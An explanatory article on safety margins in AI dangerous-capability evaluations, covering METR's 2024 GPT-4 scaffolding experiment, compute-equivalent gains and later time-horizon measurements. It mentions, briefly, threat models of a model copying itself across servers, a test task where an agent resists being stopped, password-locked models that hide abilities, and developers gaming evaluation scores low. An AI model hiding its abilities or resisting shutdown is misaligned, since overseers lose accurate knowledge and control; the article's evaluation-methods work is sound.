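# Safety margins for post-training gains in AI capability evaluations: METR's 2024 study and its reception

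## Why a capability test can understate what a model will be able to do

Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do, around the time of a model's release. In some of them, they check for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone acquire a weapon. A score reflects what the model could do on the day of the test, with the prompts and tools the testers gave it. People keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, so a model that fails a test may pass it months later without anyone having trained a new one. One remedy is a safety margin, also called a safety buffer, which is an allowance between the measured score and the level of ability that counts as dangerous, to cover gains nobody has found yet. How large it should be is partly an empirical question, and METR (2024),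 a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a small experiment to get a rough idea.

### How a low score becomes a reason to release

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for these tests. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself pursues harmful goals. Test results would then inform decisions about whether to continue training the model, whether and how to release it, and how tightly to guard its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run and alter).

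A developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. If a model scores below the threshold, the developer can release it with lighter safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe, calls this reasoning an inability argument: the system is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even with every restriction removed.

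A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways the model could cause a disaster. Testing those directly would be dangerous, so the team designs substitute tasks. For example, opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, might stand in for the model earning a living online and copying itself from server to server. The model fails these tasks, even after fine-tuning (a short round of further training on examples of the task). To conclude that it is safe, one must also assume that the fine-tuning brought out what the model could do, that the model will stay incapable as people modify it, and that the red team is about as good as the model's future users at finding methods that work.

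A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the ability or only because the prompt was bad, whereas a single clean success proves that it has the ability.

Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full capability during a test. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability they measure and what the same model could reach with more elicitation. The techniques that close this gap are called post-training enhancements, a term for anything that makes an already trained model more capable.

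### Two routes to later gains

In its report on the experiment, METR describes two ways a model can become more capable after it is tested. The developer may improve it with more fine-tuning or better tools before the next round of evaluation. "Malicious or reckless" outsiders may also improve it, particularly if they have stolen the weights.

The developer's own improvements are easier to allow for because the company knows what it has changed and can test again, so the margin only has to last until the next evaluation. Improvements by others are harder to bound. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) list three such cases: models that the developer has released openly, models that have been stolen, and models that a lab's own employees can modify. Even if the weights are secure, a widely used model has many users trying many prompts, and nobody knows how to set an upper limit on what they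 will find.

Shevlane and colleagues gave an example of an ability discovered after release. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been available for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step, a technique known as chain of thought. The model already had this ability at release, but a test at that time would have missed it.

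How much a developer should allow for later gains depends on what it plans to do with the model. A company that plans to publish the weights has to allow for all the fine-tuning that other people might later do. In METR's example protocol (2024), the evaluator runs the tests, combines the results into a score, raises the score to account for possible later gains, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. The protocol does not specify the size of the adjustment, but it refers to METR's own rough estimates.

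### Measuring an enhancement in training computation

The main evidence on the size of these gains in early 2024 was a survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They sorted enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with their estimate of its "gain", the factor by which training computation would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

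| Kind | What it changes | Example | Estimated gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The model learns to operate other software | Toolformer, which uses a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on maths and factual questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | The text that the model receives | Chain of thought | About 9 on two maths benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
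| Scaffolding | The program around the model that lets it act step by step with tools | LATS, an agent that explores many possible actions and reflects on its failures | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Solution selection | The model writes many answers and a procedure picks one | A verifier that rates 100 candidate solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
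| Data generation | More or better material for fine-tuning | Coding puzzles that the model writes and solves itself | Over 22 on a coding benchmark | 0.04% | Unchanged |

The common unit is there because the original papers all report different things. Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a trivia test are not the same achievement, and there is no obvious exchange rate between them. Training computation gives one, since models trained with more of it tend to do better at most tasks. Davidson and colleagues call the resulting figure the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) and define it in four steps:

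1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the computation it would take to reach *p\** by training alone.
4. Divide: CEG = *C′*/*C*.

Karl Cobbe and colleagues tested the verifier in 2021 on maths word problems, using GPT-3 in two sizes, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model). They fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict whether a proposed solution was correct. At test time the model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, the copy rated them, and the top-rated one became the answer. With the largest set of training problems, the small model with a verifier beat the large model without one. Both sizes had trained on the same amount of text, so their training computation differed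 roughly in proportion to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the difference at a factor of 26. (175 divided by 6 is about 29; the figure of 26 fits a small model of 6.7 billion parameters, the size they use for GPT-3 elsewhere.) Because the small model beat the large one, *C′* must be higher than the large model's training computation, so the CEG is above 26.

The verifier was trained on 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens (word fragments) per solution. That is 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion used in GPT-3's original training.

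Often the literature contains no such pair of models, so the estimate needs an assumption about how scores rise with computation. A later verifier, trained on human judgements of each reasoning step, added 8 percentage points to a maths score. Elsewhere in the same study, 200 times more training computation had added 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computation, the 8 points are equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8. Estimates made this way are fragile. The same kind of extrapolation for Minerva, a maths model built on Google's PaLM, gave a 1,200,000-fold gain on one benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their Minerva figures look implausibly high.

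### What the headline figure covers

Epoch AI, a research institute that collaborated on the survey, summarised it on a web page with the same title. According to the page, some enhancements are worth 5 to 20 times more training computation, at less than 1% of the cost. The same page later gives a typical range of 5 to 30, and the paper's abstract puts most enhancements above 5 and some above 20. These differences hardly matter because the estimates are so rough. The "cost" here is the one-time computation for fine-tuning. It excludes human labour and the extra computation for every answer, which in the verifier's case is a factor of 200.

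Even so, the outsiders' route is a concern because the entry price is low. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000, and some of the enhancements they surveyed needed less than 0.01%, or $5,000. Many organisations that can't train a frontier model can spend $5,000.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. For each enhancement, they took one paper, looked for cases where a smaller enhanced model beat a larger plain one, and generally kept the highest figure that a benchmark yielded. Inventors of a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does well, which biases the sample toward large gains, while the use of lower bounds biases the estimates downward. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall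 picture.

A gain on one task may not appear on another. Toolformer was worth a factor of over 20 on maths, where it could use a calculator; about 7 on question answering; and nothing measurable on translation, even though it had a translation tool. Estimates for chain of thought, a far more general technique, also varied a lot. The figure of 9 came from the PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. This made extra compute look less effective, and chain of thought look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues redid the calculation with newer models and mostly non-mathematical tests, they got between 1.2 and 2, except on one dataset where the larger model did worse than the smaller one and the method did not work.

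So a high CEG can mean that the enhancement is powerful, or that more training computation improves scores on that test only a little. For agents, the CEG can be impossible to estimate. A bare language model cannot browse the web or run code however much training it has had, so there is no *C′*. This is a problem because many of the dangerous abilities that worry evaluators are those of agents.

Another reason not to read "5 to 20 times" as the size of a safety margin is that it compares an enhanced model with a plain one. If an evaluator has already used good prompts, tools and fine-tuning, the measured score includes part of that gain, and the evaluator needs to know how much is left. The survey could not provide that estimate because few of the papers it drew on reported how enhancements add up. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns.

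They advised developers to use the best enhancements available when testing for dangerous capabilities, and to treat even those results as a lower bound. Developers should also leave a safety buffer, so that protective measures start at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous. One way to do this is to lower the pass mark, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did by counting a task as passed at a 10% success rate. *Safety Cases* instead proposes measuring the margin by task difficulty. If a model can manage only an easy version of a cyberattack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and a real attack.

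Davidson and colleagues added that both needs might shrink if developers watched how customers used the model after release and cut off risky enhancements as they appeared. That works only while the developer controls access, because nobody can withdraw a model once other people have its weights.

### An attempt at a forecast

A buffer has to cover a period of time, so it would help to know how fast the gains accumulate. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, a group that was developing risk assessments for advanced models. An Alignment Forum post introduced their write-up on 8 March 2024. They describe it as incomplete, with "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work", and published it to get comments before running experiments.

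Their question was the one that matters for stolen or open weights: if the model stays the same and only the enhancements improve, how much more capable does it get each year? They started from the CEG figures in the survey, added some of their own, and marked them down by judgement to fit an imagined average task. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, got 20 for question answering and 8 for the average task. Then they combined the techniques within each of the five kinds, and finally the five totals. If those totals, from highest to lowest, are *C*₀ to *C*₄, the overall gain is

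*C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴)

where *M* is a constant for how well the kinds of enhancement stack. At *M* = 1 they multiply in full, and at *M* = 0 only the best one counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, and call the choice arbitrary.

With that setting, the trend was about one order of magnitude per year, so a year of new enhancements was worth a tenfold increase in training computation. The rate fell to 0.6 orders of magnitude (a factor of 4) with *M* at 0.3 and rose to 1.6 (a factor of 40) with *M* at 0.8. This tenfold spread is large for a change in one guessed constant, and the researchers ask readers not to take the central number too seriously.

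Lifland and colleagues list totals for October 2023 that range from 16 for tools to 169 for data, and the formula combines them into an overall gain of about 45,000. This number is hard to interpret. They doubt that any enhancement could bring GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, up to GPT-4's level at competitive programming. If they are right, the gain for that model and task is capped below 10,000. They also note that newer enhancements tend to use more computation per answer, so part of the trend comes simply from using more computation.

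The researchers had little evidence on how gains combine when techniques are used together, and what they had surprised them. They had assumed that LATS simply replaced ReAct, an older agent design. On one question-answering benchmark, ReAct alone gave a gain of about 4 and LATS alone about 400, but the two together gave roughly 1,850, slightly more than the product of the separate gains. This result comes from a single benchmark, and the conversion from scores to computation is based on the results of just two models.

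By the end of the exercise, they no longer favored CEG as a measure, at least over long periods, and recommended that later work look mostly at raw performance. They wanted experiments that kept the base model fixed, tested enhancements alone and in combination, and used tasks closer to the dangerous ones. METR published a small experiment with some of these features on 15 March 2024, a week after the post.

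## METR's experiment of March 2024

METR kept the underlying model fixed, as Lifland and colleagues had recommended, and counted how many computer tasks it could complete as its training and tools improved. It reported the results as success rates rather than converting them into the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues used. METR first measured how much OpenAI's own post-training had improved GPT-4 as an agent, and found that the success rate had risen from 5% to 30%. It then tried to improve the agent further and added 8 percentage points, a gain that may be due to chance.

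### Models and scaffolds

OpenAI made several versions of GPT-4 from one base model, the network after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. METR tested the base model and the versions OpenAI released in March 2023 (gpt-4-0314) and June 2023 (gpt-4-0613). According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company had fine-tuned the June version to recognise when to use a tool and to reply in the format the tool requires. An agent does this at every step, so the update was likely to improve performance. METR also tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, for comparison.

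METR left GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and more capable model, off the list because it probably had a different base model. If so, its higher scores could not be attributed to post-training alone. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) is consistent with that guess. It introduced GPT-4 Turbo as the "next generation" of GPT-4, with knowledge of events up to April 2023, a month after the original GPT-4 came out.

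To turn the models into agents, METR wrote four scaffolding programs, which carry out each action the model writes and add the result to its prompt. They roughly retrace a year of METR's development work:

- "Basic" has a short prompt that explains the agent's situation and how to format an action. The only tools are a command line and Python.
- "Chat" uses OpenAI's chat message format and its function calling.
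- "All tools" adds tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images. It also has adjusted prompts and breaks less easily.
- "All tools + RM" has the model propose 8 actions at every step. A reward model (RM) rates them, and the agent takes the one with the highest rating.

METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the action-generating model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The reward model resembles the maths verifier in Davidson and colleagues' survey, but it chooses between single steps instead of finished solutions. Because the top agent includes some fine-tuning, METR's share of the improvement doesn't come from scaffolding and tools alone.

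The researchers ran the basic scaffold with all three GPT-4 versions. They ran the three richer scaffolds with the June version, and all four scaffolds with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They did not test the base model or the March release with the richer scaffolds, so the experiment can't show how much those scaffolds would help a model with less post-training.

### The tasks

The test consisted of 195 tasks in 12 families, which METR calls a "grab bag". Some tasks came from public benchmarks, and METR's staff wrote others. In families with fewer than ten tasks, the agent attempted each task three times, so each of those tasks counts three times in the total. The table groups the families by METR's categories.

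| Category | Families | Tasks | Share of the score | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering and reasoning | 4 | 151 | 61% | Answer questions from the GAIA and GPQA benchmarks, make rough numerical estimates without the internet, find the input that maximises an unknown function |
| Coding and computer systems | 6 | 41 | 36% | Solve programming puzzles, repair servers, build a small web service, copy a simple web game, keep a process running while another program tries to stop it |
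| Cybersecurity | 1 | 2 | 2% | Solve two hacking puzzles labelled "Very Easy" |
| AI research and development | 1 | 1 | 1% | Fine-tune an image classifier to recognise food |

METR had not used any of these tasks to develop or train its agents, and it dropped some candidates that it had used. A scaffold can become fitted to the problems its builders test it on, and its gains then don't carry over to other problems. The researchers also believed that the tasks were absent from the models' pretraining data. For instance, the nine programming puzzles came from the December 2023 edition of Advent of Code, an annual contest, and all the models in the experiment predate it.

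Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. The whole prompt counted towards this total again at every step, and the prompt grew as the agent worked, so the budget allowed less work than its size suggests. Agents with a reward model used about twice as many tokens per step, since the reward model had to process everything too. But success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the results much. METR could check this afterwards because it had not told the agents their budget, so they could not have paced their work to fit it.

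### Results

With the basic scaffold, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5±2% of the task set and the June 2023 version on 30±6%. METR reports this gain as 26 percentage points, although the rounded rates differ by 25. With all tools and the reward model, the June version reached 38±6%. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculated by repeatedly resampling the tasks and recomputing the score.

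On these tasks, the gain from OpenAI's post-training is well outside the margin of error. It is about as large as the gain from moving the full agent, with all its tools and the reward model, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, the next generation of model.

METR describes the second gain, of 8 points, as not statistically significant, though a rough calculation shows that it is close. If the two scores, each with an interval of ±6 points, were independent, the interval for their difference would be about ±8.5, and the gain could be anything from just below zero to about 16 points. But the scores are not independent, because both agents attempted the same tasks. For such cases, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model tests published later that year, recommends comparing the two models question by question. Much of the noise comes from some questions being harder than others,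 and that part largely cancels out when the same questions are hard for both models. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two agents' results, for example, the interval would shrink to ±6, and the gain would be significant.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also gives a reason to widen the interval, because it says errors should account for grouping when questions are related. METR sampled individual tasks rather than families, which treats 38 similar estimation problems as independent evidence. METR gives neither an interval for the difference nor the correlation, so readers can't tell which correction is larger. The data are compatible with either a real gain of several points or no gain.

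The experiment found a large gain from the developer's training and a small, uncertain further gain from scaffolding and tools.

Scaffolding can also lower a model's score. METR tested two agents designed by others: an August 2023 version of AutoGPT, a popular open-source program, and an implementation of ReAct, the older agent design that Lifland and colleagues had looked at. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. ReAct did very poorly until METR added its own code for cutting off long outputs and stopping commands that hang. A tester who uses a ready-made agent may therefore get a low score that has little to do with the model.

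METR wanted stronger agents to compare with its own, but found few that suited its tasks. LATS, the agent design with the large gains in the two earlier studies, works only if an agent can submit an answer, get feedback and try again. METR's tasks do not allow this, so METR did not test LATS.

### Why post-training made such a difference

The first gain is surprisingly large compared with OpenAI's figures. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared the base model with the post-trained one on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed more, for example rising from 20% to 32% on a school maths contest and falling from 90% to 77% on a microeconomics paper. OpenAI concluded that post-training did not substantially change what the base model could do.

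One difference is that the exams required less of the model. The prompt contained worked examples with explanations, and the model only had to continue the pattern and end with the letter of an answer. An agent has to write valid commands, read the output, notice its mistakes and keep going until it has an answer to submit. A base model's only training for this is predicting text. METR included a demonstration of agent behaviour in its prompt, but the score was still only 5%.

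Question answering and reasoning tasks made up 61% of the score, so even if all of the base model's successes had been in that category, it would have solved only about 8% of those tasks. The questions were harder than most of the exam questions, and some needed web browsing. Still, much of the jump to 30% probably came from the model learning to act as an agent, using knowledge it already had.

### METR's reading

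METR concluded from the first gain that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before they test it for dangerous abilities. An evaluator who tested only the base model would have seen an agent that failed 19 times out of 20 and missed most of the capability OpenAI got from the same network within months. METR's elicitation guidelines make this fine-tuning the first step of an evaluation and add that the model should not be noticeably worse than earlier generations at basics such as using its tools in the right format.

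METR's second, more tentative conclusion was that once a model has had competent fine-tuning for agency, it appears that "it is not easy to dramatically increase" its capability, and therefore its danger. The researchers had made a real effort and gained 8 points. But they called the results inconclusive and said they expected "substantial headroom to remain".

These two statements are compatible. The small gain came from one team that tried a handful of techniques, so it is evidence about how hard the next improvement is to find, but much weaker evidence about how much improvement is possible. In its summary of the work, METR thought it likely that someone could do "significantly better", especially with access to the weights or a more flexible way of fine-tuning.

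METR reasons similarly in the evaluation protocol it published alongside the experiment. If a developer's team spends a month on elicitation and can't get much more out of a model, METR counts that as "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. However, the team may have missed an easy trick, and general progress on agents may later reduce the work needed to achieve such gains.

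Beth Barnes, METR's founder and head of research, described the same pattern that July in an interview with Filan (2024), *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. She said GPT-4 had improved a lot through OpenAI's continued post-training, but nobody had found a single prompting trick that transformed it. When METR tested GPT-4 before its release, the team forecast how quickly the public would get it to do things the team had thought impossible. The public's discoveries fell at the low end of those forecasts. This evidence is useful because it covers many users, while the experiment covers one team, but it rests on Barnes's recollection and includes no numbers.

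Barnes did not think any of this put a limit on what GPT-4 could do. "We don't have good evidence of upper bounds," she told Filan. She would be more reassured if a model failed to learn a necessary skill even with fine-tuning. Evaluators could, for instance, collect many examples of moments when an agent has to decide whether its strategy is promising or it should start again, and train the model to make that choice. If the model could not learn to do so, they would have reason to think better prompts and tools would not be enough either. But in most cases she knew of, models given a reasonably large set of examples did about as well as people.

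### Limits in both directions

METR lists reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks that it expected to be about the right difficulty for these agents, and for some families it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if that agent succeeded at least once. This is a sensible way to detect differences between agents with a small test, but it also inflates those differences. Tasks that every agent solves, or that none can, bring two agents' scores closer together, and METR had removed many of them. Both gains would probably be smaller on a test with an even spread of difficulty.

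The researchers also spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt. They think more work would have raised its score and narrowed the first gap, but they point out that this work would itself have been a form of elicitation. It would have reduced the part of GPT-4's improvement by June 2023 that came from OpenAI's training, without changing the total improvement.

Most of the reasons the numbers might be too low concern METR's own 8 points. METR could fine-tune models only through OpenAI's online service. The service offered supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples, and probably adjusted only a small set of parameters. OpenAI had said in November 2023 that, in its early attempts, getting meaningful improvements from fine-tuning took more work with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. A thief with a copy of the weights would not have these restrictions and could, for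 instance, use reinforcement learning to reward the model for finishing tasks. METR also skipped some obvious techniques, such as training the model on recordings of people doing tasks well, although it did use human ratings to train the reward model.

So the poor prompt exaggerates the developer's contribution, and the restricted access leads to an underestimate of what outsiders could add. If both were improved, the two gains might well be closer than 25 points and 8.

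The comparison between model generations is also biased, because METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the weaker model would have benefited from methods designed for it, the gap between the two generations is smaller than it appears, and post-training adds more capability than one generation does.

Dangerous capabilities prompted the experiment, but none of its tasks tested them directly. METR hoped only that improvements on ordinary tasks would give some indication of improvements on dangerous ones. The three tasks in cybersecurity and AI research together made up 3% of the score, so an agent could have become much better at either without visibly changing the total. METR suggests that there may be more room for easy gains in these areas, because they may be further from the tasks that OpenAI had already trained its models to do well.

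## From a measured gap to a safety margin, and what later measurements show

An evaluator can't directly compare a gain of 8 percentage points on a mixed set of tasks with a danger threshold. METR's elicitation guidelines and example protocol provide the steps for relating the two. The guidelines are meant to help evaluators shrink the elicitation gap before scoring the model, and the protocol has a scale on which they can add a margin for whatever gap remains.

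### Fixing what is easy to fix

The evaluator keeps a development set and a test set of tasks. They can fine-tune the model, rewrite prompts and improve tools as often as they like on the development set, but the score comes from the test set. After some basic fine-tuning, they read the failed runs and classify each failure as spurious, real or a tradeoff, using the categories in METR's guidelines.

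A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability. For example, a bug may cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with plenty of its token budget left. A bug fix or a little training would solve the problem on almost any task. The evaluator therefore corrects spurious failures wherever they appear, including on the test set, and may count the run as a success. One way to recognise a spurious failure is to ask whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake.

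A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to train such failures away on the development tasks but does not correct any that appear on the test set, because that would amount to doing the task for the model.

In a tradeoff, a fix that improves performance on one task hurts it on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry may cause more mistakes on other tasks. The evaluator can treat tradeoffs as spurious and fix them at test time, or fix the most important ones on the development tasks and count the rest as failures. The second option gives a lower score, so the safety margin has to cover more.

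Counting a failed run as a success puts part of the safety margin into the score itself. METR intended this because it wanted the score to reflect what moderate effort could achieve, without the evaluator having to make all of that effort. Evaluators should take this into account when they choose a margin. If a model has already had the basic fine-tuning, adding the 26 points that GPT-4 gained from OpenAI's post-training would count much of that gain twice.

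This leaves the evaluator a lot of discretion, and a developer that tests its own model may prefer a low score. METR suggests that an outside reviewer read the transcripts of the test runs and check that the evaluator classified each remaining failure correctly. If the score falls noticeably after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. It also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

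At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that they believe the safety margin is sufficient. METR recommends checking these declarations later. Another team can try to beat the score, and the evaluators can compare their projection with how well future agents perform.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expected.

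### Turning points into hours

A margin in percentage points depends on the mix of tasks. Adding fifty easy tasks to a test changes how many points the same improvement in the agent produces. METR's protocol avoids this by grouping tasks according to how long they take a person and giving every group equal weight. Level *n* covers tasks of roughly 4^*n* to 4^(*n*+1) minutes. Level 0 therefore has tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and the next four levels run up to about 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. The highest level, level 6, ends at about 256 hours.

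The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages. The sum is *L*, and the horizon score in hours is

*H* = 4^*L* / 60

An agent that solves every task on levels 0 to 2 and none above has *L* = 3, so *H* is 64 minutes, the upper limit of level 2. When an agent's results are more mixed, successes on harder levels offset failures on easier ones. An enhancement that raises *L* by *d* points multiplies *H* by 4^*d*.

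METR suggested a threshold of one hour for these scores and called it very conservative. For a model scoring below that, it considered a catastrophe unlikely (a risk of at most about 0.1%) whether the developer keeps the model, uses it, releases it, or builds an improved version with up to four times the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods).

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and not METR's. Suppose an agent's success rates on levels 0 to 4 are 1, 0.7, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, with nothing above that. Then *L* is 2.45 and *H* is 0.50 hours. Now suppose that later enhancements add the same number of points on each of levels 1 to 4. (On level 0 there is no room for improvement.)

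| Points added on levels 1 to 4 | *L* | *H* in hours | Factor | Below one hour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45 | 0.50 | 1 | Yes |
| 8 | 2.77 | 0.78 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 16.5 | 3.11 | 1.24 | 2.5 | No |
| 26 | 3.49 | 2.10 | 4.2 | No |

The 8 and 26 points are METR's and OpenAI's gains from the experiment, and 16.5 is roughly the upper end of the uncertainty range for METR's gain, if the two scores behind it are treated as independent. The agent passes with a margin of 8 points and fails with 16.5 or 26. It would reach one hour at about 12.6 points, well within the uncertainty around METR's 8, so the experiment can't show whether the margin is large enough for a model like this one.

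An evaluator could also leave the score unchanged and lower the limit. Dividing a one-hour limit by the factors in the table gives about 39, 24 and 14 minutes.

The example probably exaggerates the effect. METR's experiment used different tasks, chosen to be about the right difficulty for its agents, so gains at the top and bottom of the scale would likely be smaller. If the agent gained 26 points only on levels 1 and 2, *H* would be 1.02 hours instead of 2.10.

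More importantly, METR meant the one-hour bound to apply to the measured score without adjustment. By that rule, the agent in the example passes at 0.50 hours. The bound was already conservative and allowed for a fourfold scale-up, so adding a margin counts some of the same risk twice. The full margin makes more sense when the threshold is the level of ability that a threat analysis identifies as dangerous.

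METR also had not checked that *H* rises smoothly as a model or its scaffolding improves. It has since replaced the formula with the 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, defines as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR finds that length by fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's successes and failures. The old and new scores should be close if success falls off symmetrically on a logarithmic scale of task length, but they are not interchangeable.

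Evidence on the newer measure suggests that a fixed factor is a poor way to state a safety margin. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI; above 30 minutes, difficulty climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of 10. A model that scores 5 minutes may need a larger safety factor than one that scores an hour.

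### Changing the scaffold

METR returned to the question of scaffolding in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then put a lot of work into their own coding-agent programs, Claude Code and Codex, and sceptics suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds were limiting the models' performance. METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their time horizons with those it had measured using its own scaffolds.

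The comparison was with ReAct for Opus 4.5 and with Triframe for GPT-5. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, which is closely related to METR's best agent from 2024, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Codex may have done worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant. Informal tests with earlier models had not shown major improvements either.

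METR had also wondered whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the horizon. This also gives a little evidence about the effect of computation per answer, but only for giving an agent a longer run, not for having it write a hundred solutions and choosing the best.

These results support a small margin for scaffolding, at least once an evaluator has a competent scaffold. But the measurements could have missed a modest gain, such as the 1.6-fold gain that 8 points produced in the worked example. In March, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. Some of that error cancels when both scaffolds are tested on the same tasks, but METR published no interval for the ratio between the two scaffolds' horizons.

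The wrappers METR used to run the two products were also rough. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, which resembles one of the spurious failures in METR's guidelines. The scoring program rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces, and METR had to rescore them. The researcher thought modest changes, such as a prompt telling the agents not to give up early, might improve their performance moderately.

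Preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. An evaluator who uses only one scaffold could underestimate one of these models, so the guidelines' advice to try several versions and keep the best still seems sound.

### Changing the model

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI could fine-tune them without the restrictions METR had faced in 2024. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models.

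This approach replaces much of the margin with a measurement. If a capable team has already tried to build the worst case, the evaluator only has to allow for what a better team or a later technique could add. The result supports a small margin for these models in 2025. It is weaker evidence about what people will be able to do with the same weights a few years later, and it comes from a company that wanted to release the models.

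A METR experiment from April 2026 provides contrary evidence. It tested how well reasoning models follow instructions about their own written reasoning, and is summarised in METR's *Notes*, a list of informal research updates. The researchers fine-tuned four models on small sets of examples and then tested them on tasks unlike the training tasks. The average score rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

This gain is smaller in points than METR's gain with GPT-4, but it triples the score and took only a small amount of training. An evaluator with a 5% safety threshold would have called the average model safe before the fine-tuning and unsafe after it. The result fits METR's earlier suspicion about skills that developers have not trained. For such skills, an evaluator has more reason to run a fine-tuning experiment than to use a margin measured on coding tasks.

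METR's reports on OpenAI's models come closest to the later check that the guidelines call for. After testing GPT-5 in 2025, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models operating outside anyone's control. That November, METR tested one such successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, only 1.2 times GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR considered this increase in line with the trend.

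But the estimate for the newer model ranged from 75 to 350 minutes, so its true horizon could be shorter than GPT-5's or more than twice as long. METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish. Because the newer model was a separate release, the comparison doesn't isolate the gains that further elicitation could have produced in GPT-5 itself.

### Where horizons stand now

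Leading models passed one hour some time ago. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Its source is METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

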